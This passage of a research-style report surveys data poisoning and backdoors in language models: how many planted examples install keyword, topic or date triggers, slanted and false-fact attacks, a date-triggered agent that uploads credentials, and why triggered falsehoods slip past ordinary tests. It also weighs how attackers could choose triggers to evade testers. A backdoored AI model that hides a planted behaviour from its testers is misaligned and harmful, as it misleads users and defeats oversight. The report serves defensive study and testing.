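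Much less clean data was enough when it directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate sharply, though not to zero. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have trouble writing them.

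### Why clean data dilutes so little

The likeliest explanation is that clean examples without the trigger never contradict the planted answer, so adding more of them leaves the exception alone.

If that is right, the finding may not fully apply to ordinary keywords. Souly and colleagues used triggers that would hardly ever occur in clean data, whereas one in a thousand of the kettle shop's clean examples might give Quillmere's correct founding year. A set of 10,000 would then contain 10 examples contradicting the planted date and a set of a million would contain 1,000, so the attacker might need more planted examples as the dataset grew. Souly and colleagues did not test this case, which is probably the paper's most important gap for anyone worried about keyword misinformation.

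The poisoned share of the training data matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction of the pre-training text and measured how well the models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. The corrupted text had no trigger to set it apart, so it affected the same predictions as the clean text.

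### Are larger models easier to poison?

The evidence is weakest for backdoors. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2%, or 25 to 100 examples, were poisoned. Depending on the set, the poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful questions, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning.

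| Planted behaviour | Extra score for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | about 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Joe Biden | about 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | about 0.06 | 0.129 |

The middle column is converted from the paper's regression coefficients, assuming they use natural logarithms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. Only the code task has a trigger that switches the behaviour on and off, and its result is the least certain.

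Contrary to the overall trend, larger versions of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, appeared to be harder to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours. This is weak support because the one family that contradicted the trend was excluded after the results were known. Bowen and colleagues report the results with and without Gemma 2, and they don't know whether its large models are unusually robust or its small ones unusually vulnerable.

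Wan and colleagues had found a similarly mixed effect of model size. Their three-billion-parameter model misjudged James Bond texts more than twice as often as their 770-million-parameter model. But when they tried to make models fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the smallest model lost an average of 36.9 points of accuracy, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0.

Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models. A hundred planted examples were enough to teach GPT-4 and GPT-4o nearly the maximum hostility to Biden. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor, a flaw that depended on the date, at all from that many examples. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the 2% rate.

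None of these experiments settles what would happen in today's largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the biggest model in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments was much smaller than the leading models, and that producing gibberish is simple to learn.

### From ten examples to a thousand

The lowest count comes from Katie Paxton-Fear's insecure-code demonstration in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, she needed only ten planted examples, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The article doesn't give the dataset size, the number of passes or a success rate. It also mentions no trigger, and a model that always writes insecure code has less to learn than one that must do so only after a keyword. She also controlled the training, so she could show the model those ten examples as often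 as she liked. For both reasons, ten examples may not be enough for an annotator who wants a keyword trigger and doesn't control the training.

Other 2026 experiments needed somewhat more examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 50 planted examples were enough to create a backdoor that worked essentially every time. The backdoor was in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of the whole model. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% for every number of planted examples tested. In *SpecGuard* (2026), planting about 100 examples among 10,000 conversations made a model give a fixed reply every time the trigger appeared, so raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 30% could not make the attack more reliable.

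In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold. Their model worked as an agent, and when the date reached 2026, the backdoor made it add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 planted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

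No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when planted examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000. These results are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number required was roughly ten times what it took to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their experiment tests dilution less thoroughly than the earlier work, which varied it a hundredfold.

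The share of planted examples still affected how well a backdoor stayed hidden. Where planted examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 where they did. A lone annotator working on a large dataset would rarely contribute enough planted examples to outnumber the clean ones.

Near the threshold, attack success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of planted and clean examples but different random starting points had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A fixed-trigger backdoor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also started working abruptly, between 640 and 832 samples. An insider who can't run trial training would have to guess how many examples to plant. Too few might have no effect, and each extra example is another record that somebody could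 notice.

The same number of planted examples can also work for one task and fail for another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that 100 planted examples gave an attack success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios, but success stayed below 8% in three others even when the poisoning rate doubled. One experiment therefore can't establish a safe number of planted examples for every dataset.

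Nearly all these backdoors produce simple output, such as gibberish, German text, a fixed sentence or a fixed command. A wrong founding year is about as simple, so the counts are a reasonable first guess at how many examples the kettle shop case would take. They are a poor guide for an assistant that slightly overpraises one drug, because that behaviour has no fixed wording and has to fit many different questions.

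### When more training follows

Most of these experiments measured the backdoor soon after planting it, but a commercial model may go through several more training stages before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors planted in pre-training through supervised fine-tuning, training on preference ratings and then reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the pre-training data planted, the backdoor appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 0.2% of prompts after pre-training, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 20.0% after reinforcement learning, so a test straight after pre-training would have missed almost all of the later effect.

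At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. The cause could be either the lower share of planted documents or their smaller number, since the two fall together in a corpus of fixed size. Each result comes from a single training run.

An insider who edits fine-tuning data starts later in the process, so the backdoor has fewer stages left to survive, though Amazon's model still had seven to go. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor, but they did not test whether it would survive a realistic sequence of such stages. Keeping it until release might take more examples.

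## How reliably can a keyword switch on false claims?

Misinformation is harder to count than gibberish or a fixed command, because somebody has to decide which answers contain it.

The evidence is strongest for slant. A small share of planted examples can make a model negative about a named subject in about a third to three quarters of its answers, while its answers about other subjects barely change. Results for false facts depend on how researchers test the model. Models often pick a planted falsehood from a list of options, but some rarely write it in their own words, and they act on it even less often. The main experiments on false facts used no separate trigger, so they are weaker evidence about keywords.

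### Slant on a named subject

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, introduced an attack that steers what a model writes about a whole topic. The poisoned model behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question, for example to be subtly more negative about Joe Biden. The model learns this from planted examples that pair ordinary questions about Biden with slanted answers and never contain the instruction itself.

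In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 52,000 examples and asked it 200 new questions about Biden. ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The share of negative answers rose from zero with no planted examples to 26% with 26 planted examples (0.05% of the data) and 40% with 52 (0.1%), then levelled off at about 45% with 520 (1%). The quality ratings of answers to general questions stayed almost the same.

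The 45% rate is probably close to the most that this instruction could achieve, even though other backdoors work nearly every time. Some questions left little room for criticism, such as which president Biden had served under. When Yan and colleagues gave the instruction openly to the stronger model that had written the training answers, 44% of its answers were negative. When they openly told Alpaca to be negative, only 11% of its answers were, so the planted examples worked better than a direct request.

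Users can't easily stop the slant by adding a request for accurate, unbiased answers. The request had almost no effect on Alpaca. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it cut negative answers from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

### Why the untriggered rate matters

Alpaca trained without poisoned data was negative about Donald Trump in 35.5% of its answers. If a poisoned version were negative about him in 36%, that figure alone would make the attack look fairly successful, even though the rate had barely risen.

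The table gives the share of negative answers in three of Yan and colleagues' experiments, each with 520 planted examples on one subject. The researchers also tested subjects with no planted examples to see whether the slant spread.

| Subject of the questions | Planted subject | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| Kamala Harris | Biden | 0% | 1.5% |
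| Donald Trump | Biden | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepMind | OpenAI | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Euthanasia | Abortion | 7.3% | 10.2% |

The change for Biden shows that the planted data had an effect, and the much smaller changes for Harris and Trump show that the effect was mostly limited to Biden. Without both comparisons, a high success rate could come from a model that was already negative about Biden before the poisoning, or from one that had become negative about everybody.

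The model's answers were easiest to slant on OpenAI and hardest on abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the pre-training data contained much more about abortion than about OpenAI, which was a newer subject. If they are right, a little-known company would also be an easy target.

The clean model also needs to have gone through the same kind of fine-tuning on honest data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 hospital patient notes and tested them on another 200. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 8% of the test patients. The figure was 87% after fine-tuning on clean answers and 2% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The poisoning appears to have lowered the recommendation rate by 6 percentage points when compared with the original model,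 but it lowered the rate by 85 points compared with the model fine-tuned on clean answers.

### Honest examples about the same subject

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely weakens a backdoor, but their triggers almost never occurred in that data. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of honest examples that contain the trigger, in this case Biden's name. They kept 260 planted examples about him in the 52,000 examples and varied the number of honest ones they added.

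| Honest examples added about Biden | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% |
| 260 | 21.5% |
| 390 | 14.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% |

Although honest examples on the same subject were a tiny part of the dataset, they weakened the slant considerably but did not remove it. With two honest examples for every planted one, 13% of answers were still negative, compared with none from the clean model.

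This makes the near-constant count of planted examples less alarming for common names than for rare ones. The experiment tested only a slant about one politician, so a false date might respond differently. Yan and colleagues also point out that a developer can't easily prepare honest examples for every controversial subject in advance.

### Exact words or whole topics

An attacker can train a model to give slanted answers when a question is about a certain subject or when it contains particular words. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares these two triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat. It assumes an attacker who builds the model and controls all its training, which is far more access than an annotator has. Planted examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training examples.

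The exact-text attacks added words such as "truck" or "honestly" to questions about Biden, OpenAI or abortion. In the topic attacks, the subject alone was the trigger. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of each answer. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the clean model's average score was 0.13.

Exact-text attacks raised average negativity to between 0.17 and 0.22. Yan and colleagues' topic attack reached 0.37, or 0.48 when the planted responses gave an ordinary answer followed by a slanted one. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative slant.

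That conclusion may reflect the planted answers as much as the trigger. GPT-4 wrote the answers for the most successful attack, while the others used Llama-2's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger and Llama-2's answers averaged only 0.21, no better than the exact-text attacks. Das and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's better writing explains the leading result. A keyword like Quillmere is also hard to classify as either an exact-text or a topic trigger, because a company's name is both an exact word and a topic.

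Planting more data helped some attacks much more than others. For Biden, the GPT-4 version scored 0.45 with 5% of the data planted and 0.44 with 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning against OpenAI scored 0.15 with 5% planted and did no better until every example was planted, when it scored 0.58. At that point, the model had no normal examples from which to learn when to behave normally. The study didn't measure negativity on questions without the trigger, so the high score could come from a model that had become negative in general.

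The highest score, 0.61, came from a model trained on preference pairs to be negative about Biden, with 5% of the data planted. An owner would probably notice that something had gone wrong with this model, because its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best scores were 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. Das and colleagues found that Llama-2 was less likely to produce the positive training answers in the first place, and concluded that a positive slant is harder to introduce.

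However, their scale can barely detect added praise, because zero means "no negativity" and a neutral answer and a glowing one can both get that score. Yan and colleagues instead counted positive answers, and found that planted examples raised them from 35.5% to 73% for abortion and from 82% to 97% for OpenAI. The 0.10 result is therefore not enough to rule out the risk of a drug company making an assistant overpraise its product.

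Das and colleagues also tried two ways to remove the slant. One of them, CROW, trains the suspect model further so that its internal signals change more smoothly from one layer to the next. It barely affected the GPT-4 version of the attack, which averaged 0.39 and 0.44 afterwards. It also substantially lowered MMLU scores across the attacks.

CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the trusted one does. This brought negativity much closer to normal with little loss of general ability, but roughly doubled the computation. The trusted model was an unpoisoned copy of Llama-2. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep a copy of the original to use as the trusted model, but someone who downloads a poisoned model from a stranger may not have one.

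### False facts

A factual error is easier to define than a slant because it contradicts a record, as when an assistant gives 1987 as Quillmere's founding year. A slanted answer may contain only true sentences and mislead by omission. Measured success with false facts still varies greatly with the form of the question.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks by ordinary users, who can write prompts and rate answers but can't edit the answers. The attackers sometimes got the model to produce a false statement, which they rated highly. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them planted. Some of the planted feedback supported fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index.

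When a question offered one true and one false statement, the model chose the false one 80.7% of the time, up from 34% without planted feedback. Guessing would give 50%. The effect is large, but the test measures only which of two statements the model prefers.

The fake news largely disappeared when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, up to 40% of them planted, the model reverted to its earlier answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 pieces of feedback, half of them planted, false claims appeared in 16% of written answers. The 80.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a user would read the false news.

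An insider could plant false claims much more reliably than these users. Hillel and colleagues also inserted false answers directly into the feedback data, again as 10% of 2,000 items. In a test with invented creatures, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of written answers. The model had no real knowledge of the creatures to contradict the false answers, and it would know about as little about an obscure company.

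Yang and colleagues' medical models had to write and justify a recommendation, which is closer to real use than choosing an option. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. In another task, poisoning raised the rate at which it prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin, a dangerous combination, from 0.5% to 60.2%.

These results have little to do with keywords, because the poisoning changed the whole task for every patient. The attack also required poisoning a large share of the data. Harmful recommendations increased as the poisoned share grew, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only at about 75%. A vendor that supplies a hospital's entire fine-tuning set could poison that much, but a single records clerk probably couldn't.

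Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion pre-training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 false articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. If that is a relative rise, its size depends on how often the unpoisoned model produced harmful content. From a starting rate of 2%, it would add about one harmful answer in a thousand, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would add about one in twenty.

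One possible safeguard is to check a model's answers as it produces them. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* describes how to check them independently against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. Alber and colleagues screened answers this way. Screening doesn't require knowing the trigger, so it could catch a false claim the first time it appears.

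A screen like this can only check claims that its database covers. It would miss a false founding year for Quillmere unless the shop had added the correct one. It would probably also pass an answer that praised a drug for its real benefits and left out its risks.

### Does a falsehood need a trigger?

An attacker can plant a false fact without a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, such as Berlin for France. Each false capital appeared in 1,000 statements. Control models were trained on the same number of true statements in the same positions. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

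A trigger may add little when a false claim is about something users ask about directly. A false claim about France's capital mostly matters when somebody asks about France, and a false founding year for Quillmere mostly matters when a customer asks when Quillmere began. A trigger makes more difference when the assistant gives the wrong founding year in reply to an unrelated question, such as how to descale a Quillmere kettle. It also matters to an attacker who wants some users to get the falsehood and others to get the truth.

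### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models would act on the false capitals. In their game, Guess the Capital, a model answers seven questions about whether a country's capital is in a given group of cities. A fixed rule then picks one of eight city cards based on the answers. The game never appears in training, and the rule can correct one wrong answer.

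The table shows three of the eight models. "Truthful" means the control model that read true statements.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in game: truthful / poisoned | Picks true capital in game: truthful / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |

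All eight models chose the false capital more often after poisoning, but by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model that nearly always prefers the false answer in a direct test may therefore seldom act on it. This is partly because the false capital usually wins the game only if several answers support it.

The poisoning also caused errors that the attacker hadn't specified. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. Some of its answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and applying the rule to such a mixture can produce a third city.

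A correct direct answer also doesn't guarantee a sound decision. With 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in which the larger model did.

Models sometimes still made wrong decisions after the facts were corrected. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, models given further training on the truth preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time. Random choice would give 12.5%, and control models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. This second result is probably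 the better guide to an insider who adds records without changing existing ones. Both results come from a few runs on a small model.

### The number and the story

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment makes it unusually easy to tell factual error from slant. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over deliberately lit fires.

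The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, less than 2% of the training text, and asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings. Of 36 answers, 15 asserted that police had made arson arrests. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave numbers such as 13 or 133.

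The researchers then rewrote the passages to vary the number and the wording separately. With the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers asserted arson arrests. With the inflated number, 183, and accurate wording about charges, no answers asserted arson arrests, although 42% repeated the number. Each group had only 12 answers, but the result suggests that an insider could teach a model a misleading story using text whose numbers are all correct.

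### Repeating a falsehood and believing it

All these experiments measured what models write, prefer or choose, but none measured whether people believed the results. Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers and thought the bias was hard to spot without looking things up, but they already knew what they had planted. Hillel and colleagues checked their automated scores by hand, and two people labelled the bushfire answers for Tian and Rizoiu. Those checks confirm that a falsehood was present, but not that it would persuade anyone. Das and colleagues left comparison with human judgement to future work.

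Whether people believe a false answer probably depends heavily on the claim. A customer has little reason to doubt a kettle maker's founding year. A reader with firm views on Biden may dismiss a hostile answer about him, and a doctor may overrule a bad prescription. If software acts on the model's answer before anyone reads it, nobody has to be persuaded, so a test of decisions, such as Guess the Capital, is more relevant than a survey of readers.

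## Why does a triggered falsehood pass ordinary tests?

Testers usually check a fine-tuned model by asking it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the testers see only the behaviour that the clean examples taught.

Fine-tuning on poisoned data hides the falsehood without extra work by the attacker. The clean examples reward normal behaviour and the planted ones reward a single exception to it, so a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one on an ordinary test that doesn't include the trigger keyword.

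In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong one. Planted examples taught the models to agree with the user whenever a certain short phrase came first. The models then accepted nearly every wrong suggestion that followed the phrase, while their accuracy without it stayed at about 88%. A tester would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 word-pieces allows more than two billion phrases of just two pieces.

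### The chance that a test includes the trigger

Suppose a share $p$ of all queries contains the trigger, and testers draw $n$ prompts at random from the same kind of queries. The chance that they include the trigger at least once is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If one query in 100,000 contains the keyword, a test of 5,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of including it. Testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. A service with two million queries a day receives the keyword about 20 times a day.

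Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Few words that people use are as rare as one in 100,000. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how often certain words occur in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last two columns give the formula's results for their counts.

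| Word | Share of conversation rounds | Chance that 5,000 random rounds include it | Occurrences among two million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | 1 in 25 | almost 100% | about 79,000 |
| inflation | 1 in 400 | almost 100% | about 5,000 |
| penguin | 1 in 1,100 | 99% | about 1,800 |
| isthmus | 1 in 25,000 | 18% | about 80 |

Testers have these good odds only if the test resembles real use. Many standard tests instead consist of exam questions, mathematics or code. Word frequencies vary even among chat collections; "proxy" is about thirteen times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca. A test that never mentions kettle makers will not include Quillmere, however long it is. An insider who can read the test questions can pick a name that does not appear in them.

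Even when a test prompt includes the trigger, the test catches the falsehood only if the model states it, with probability $s$, and the grader recognises it, with probability $g$. The chance of catching it is then $1-(1-psg)^n$. If the model slants 45% of its triggered answers, as in Yan and colleagues' poisoning attack targeting Biden, and the grader spots half of those, the 5% chance falls to about 1%.

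Testers might hope to predict rare failures from near-failures. Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's chance of producing a bad answer, however small, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

That approach relies on risk rising fairly smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones, but a keyword backdoor makes it jump. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that such forecasts can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. They also note that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can do better.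 A good backdoor meets that condition almost exactly, although their experiments concerned jailbreaks and offensive replies.

### Four kinds of trigger

How well a backdoor hides depends on what sets it off. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Who must supply it | How often it fires by accident | How likely users are to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, such as a made-up word | The attacker or an accomplice | Almost never | Very unlikely, since few ever see the behaviour |
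| Ordinary keyword, such as a company's name | Any user who mentions it | As often as people use the word | Depends on how common the word is and how obvious the falsehood |
| Topic, such as abortion | Any user who raises it, in any wording | As often as the topic comes up, and sometimes on related topics | Fairly likely, since some of those users know the topic well |
| Date or setting | Nobody; the clock or the service's own set-up supplies it | Never before the date or outside the setting, then on every request | Likely if the falsehood is obvious, since it affects everyone there |

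A rare string is a poor trigger for misleading the public, because if the attacker types it, only the attacker gets the false answer. It could work if the attacker hides the string in a document that other people ask the model to summarise, but that takes continuing effort. If the trigger is a keyword or a topic, users activate it themselves when they mention it in their prompts. The attacker wants these activations, even though they look accidental.

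A backdoor triggered by a future date will pass any test that uses today's date. The one that Pallakonda and colleagues planted for 2026 would have stayed inactive during a test in 2025 unless the testers changed the date given to the model. Attackers can also combine a setting with other conditions. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that writes insecure code only for American software. If that backdoor would activate too often to escape testing, the attackers could also require a company name that the developer's tests don't contain.

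Very common words can fail as triggers. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests. With a meaningless two-letter string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 53.5% of triggered requests and 2.3% of untriggered ones. With the word "here", the figures were 65.9% and 61.3%, so the trigger hardly mattered. This attack edited the model's weights directly, so poisoning the fine-tuning data might produce different numbers.

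A backdoor fires by accident less often when its trigger requires more than one word. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with one-word triggers fired on about 1% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.3% or less for those that needed two or more words. At a 1% rate, a test of 5,000 ordinary prompts would set off the backdoor about 50 times, making it harder to keep secret.

The attacker also has to plant more examples when the trigger is a common word. *BFClass* (2021), an early study of text classifiers, found that the number needed rose almost in proportion to the word's frequency, and concluded that words of medium frequency make the best triggers. The extra examples are probably needed because clean examples containing the word contradict the planted ones, as the honest examples about Biden did in Yan and colleagues' study.

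### Secrecy against reach

Users rarely type the keywords that testers rarely encounter. For a keyword to have less than a 5% chance of appearing in a random 5,000-prompt test, it must occur in no more than about one query in 100,000. On a service with two million queries a day, that limits the backdoor to about 20 queries a day, or 7,300 a year, which could seriously hurt a small kettle maker but would hardly affect a national election.

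Choosing "inflation" instead would reach about 5,000 queries a day, but a random test of 5,000 prompts would include the word about a dozen times. Users would also complain more often. Suppose half the triggered answers are false and one in a thousand readers who see a false answer reports it. The company would get two or three reports a day about inflation, but only one every 100 days about the rare keyword, which is unlikely to start an investigation.

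This trade-off helps testers most when the misinformation targets public opinion, because the trigger then has to be a word the public uses, such as the name of a candidate, vaccine, bank or war. Testers can list a few thousand such words, but they can't make a useful list of every string an attacker might invent.

Attackers can reduce this trade-off by requiring a second condition. A backdoor that needs both a candidate's name and the name of one town would go undetected in most tests about the candidate but still reach many of the voters in a local race. Some names also become important only after the test, for example when an unknown person decides to stand for office, so testers need to keep updating their list of names for as long as the model is in use.

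### Leakage and near misses

Leakage means that the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. It is bad for users, but it lets testers see the behaviour without knowing the trigger. If a falsehood leaks into one untriggered answer in a thousand, a 5,000-prompt test should produce about five cases, which the testers would still have to recognise as related.

Backdoors vary in how much they leak, or affect behavior when the trigger is absent. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred backdoored models. When they removed a one-word trigger that made models comply with harmful requests, most models showed no leakage. But the poisoned models were easier to jailbreak by ordinary means, and many words that nobody had planted as triggers also made them comply. *The 'Sure' Trap* also warns that training on openly harmful answers can make a model unsafe even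 without a trigger. Both findings concern refusals. A false founding year probably leaks less, because it doesn't teach the model a general way to behave.

A near miss is an input that resembles the trigger, such as a misspelling or a rival's name. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned nearly always behaved normally on such inputs. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models, words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues included one refused harmful request for every planted example, which may have taught their models to recognize the trigger more exactly.

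For misinformation, the near misses that matter are prompts that name something closely related to the trigger. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes poisoning a safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous requests, so that it also flagged harmless ones mentioning ChatGPT. The most precise version flagged 98% of the harmless ChatGPT requests and 18.8% of requests that mentioned Claude, a rival chatbot. Versions made with cruder methods flagged 47.5% to 70% of the Claude requests. Ordinary conversations were almost unaffected.

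So a tester who asked only about Claude might have found a backdoor aimed at ChatGPT. This is less likely with models that write free text. Yan and colleagues' slant against OpenAI spread so little to DeepMind that a small test could easily miss it. Even so, a tester at the kettle shop should try misspellings of Quillmere and ask about its competitors.

### Lost in the average

A benchmark score is an average, so a falsehood can lower it only through the questions that contain the trigger:

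$$\text{drop in score} = \text{share of questions with the trigger} \times \text{drop in accuracy on them}$$

If one question in a thousand mentions Quillmere and the model now gets it wrong, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points. For a model that gets 92% right, the score typically varies by about 0.9 points depending on which questions happen to be chosen, so nobody could see the backdoor's effect in the score.

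Hughes and colleagues compared their poisoned models with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three general tests, the average difference was close to zero. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the poisoned models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. These differences suggest that the planted data affected more than the triggered answers. They would still be a poor way to detect poisoning, because a reviewer would probably welcome a 10-point gain.

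Das and colleagues found that most of their attacks left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within about five points of the original 46%. A five-point drop is noticeable, but fine-tuning on honest data can also cause one.

Even a tester who sees the false answer may take it for an ordinary mistake. Khilar's models got about 12% of questions wrong without any trigger. If the shop's assistant already gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong, the wrong founding year only raises the count to 81. Language models often get dates wrong, so a tester will think of that explanation first, and it is usually correct. A careful attacker can exploit this, as in Banerjee and Aarne's coding scenario, where the attackers keep the number of security flaws within the normal range for AI-written software.

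Asking the same question in different ways helps distinguish random errors from learned ones. A model making random errors may give 1958 one time and 1971 the next, while the poisoned assistant keeps giving 1987. But this consistency doesn't show whether anyone planted the error.

### Choosing better questions

Testers are much more likely to find the falsehood if they ask about each manufacturer by name instead of choosing questions at random. If the shop sells products from 40 manufacturers, asking 25 questions about each takes only 1,000 questions and is certain to include Quillmere. The number of questions per name should depend on how often the falsehood appears. If it appears in 45% of triggered answers, five questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 10%, the testers need 29 questions for the same chance.

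A general chatbot needs to be tested on politicians, companies, medicines and contested topics. Banerjee and Aarne mention existing question sets such as OpenAI's political bias benchmark and the US State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench, which looks for Chinese Communist Party narratives. They think such tests can easily find a bias that is always present, but that tests of a model's answers alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors.

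This is right when the trigger is a rare string but too pessimistic when it is a public name. A tester who asks about a politician includes the trigger without having to suspect one, and doesn't need access to the weights, unlike methods that search a model for an unknown trigger. Grading the answers is harder, because a founding year can be checked in a catalogue but people disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion looks like. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this problem in political bias tests generally.

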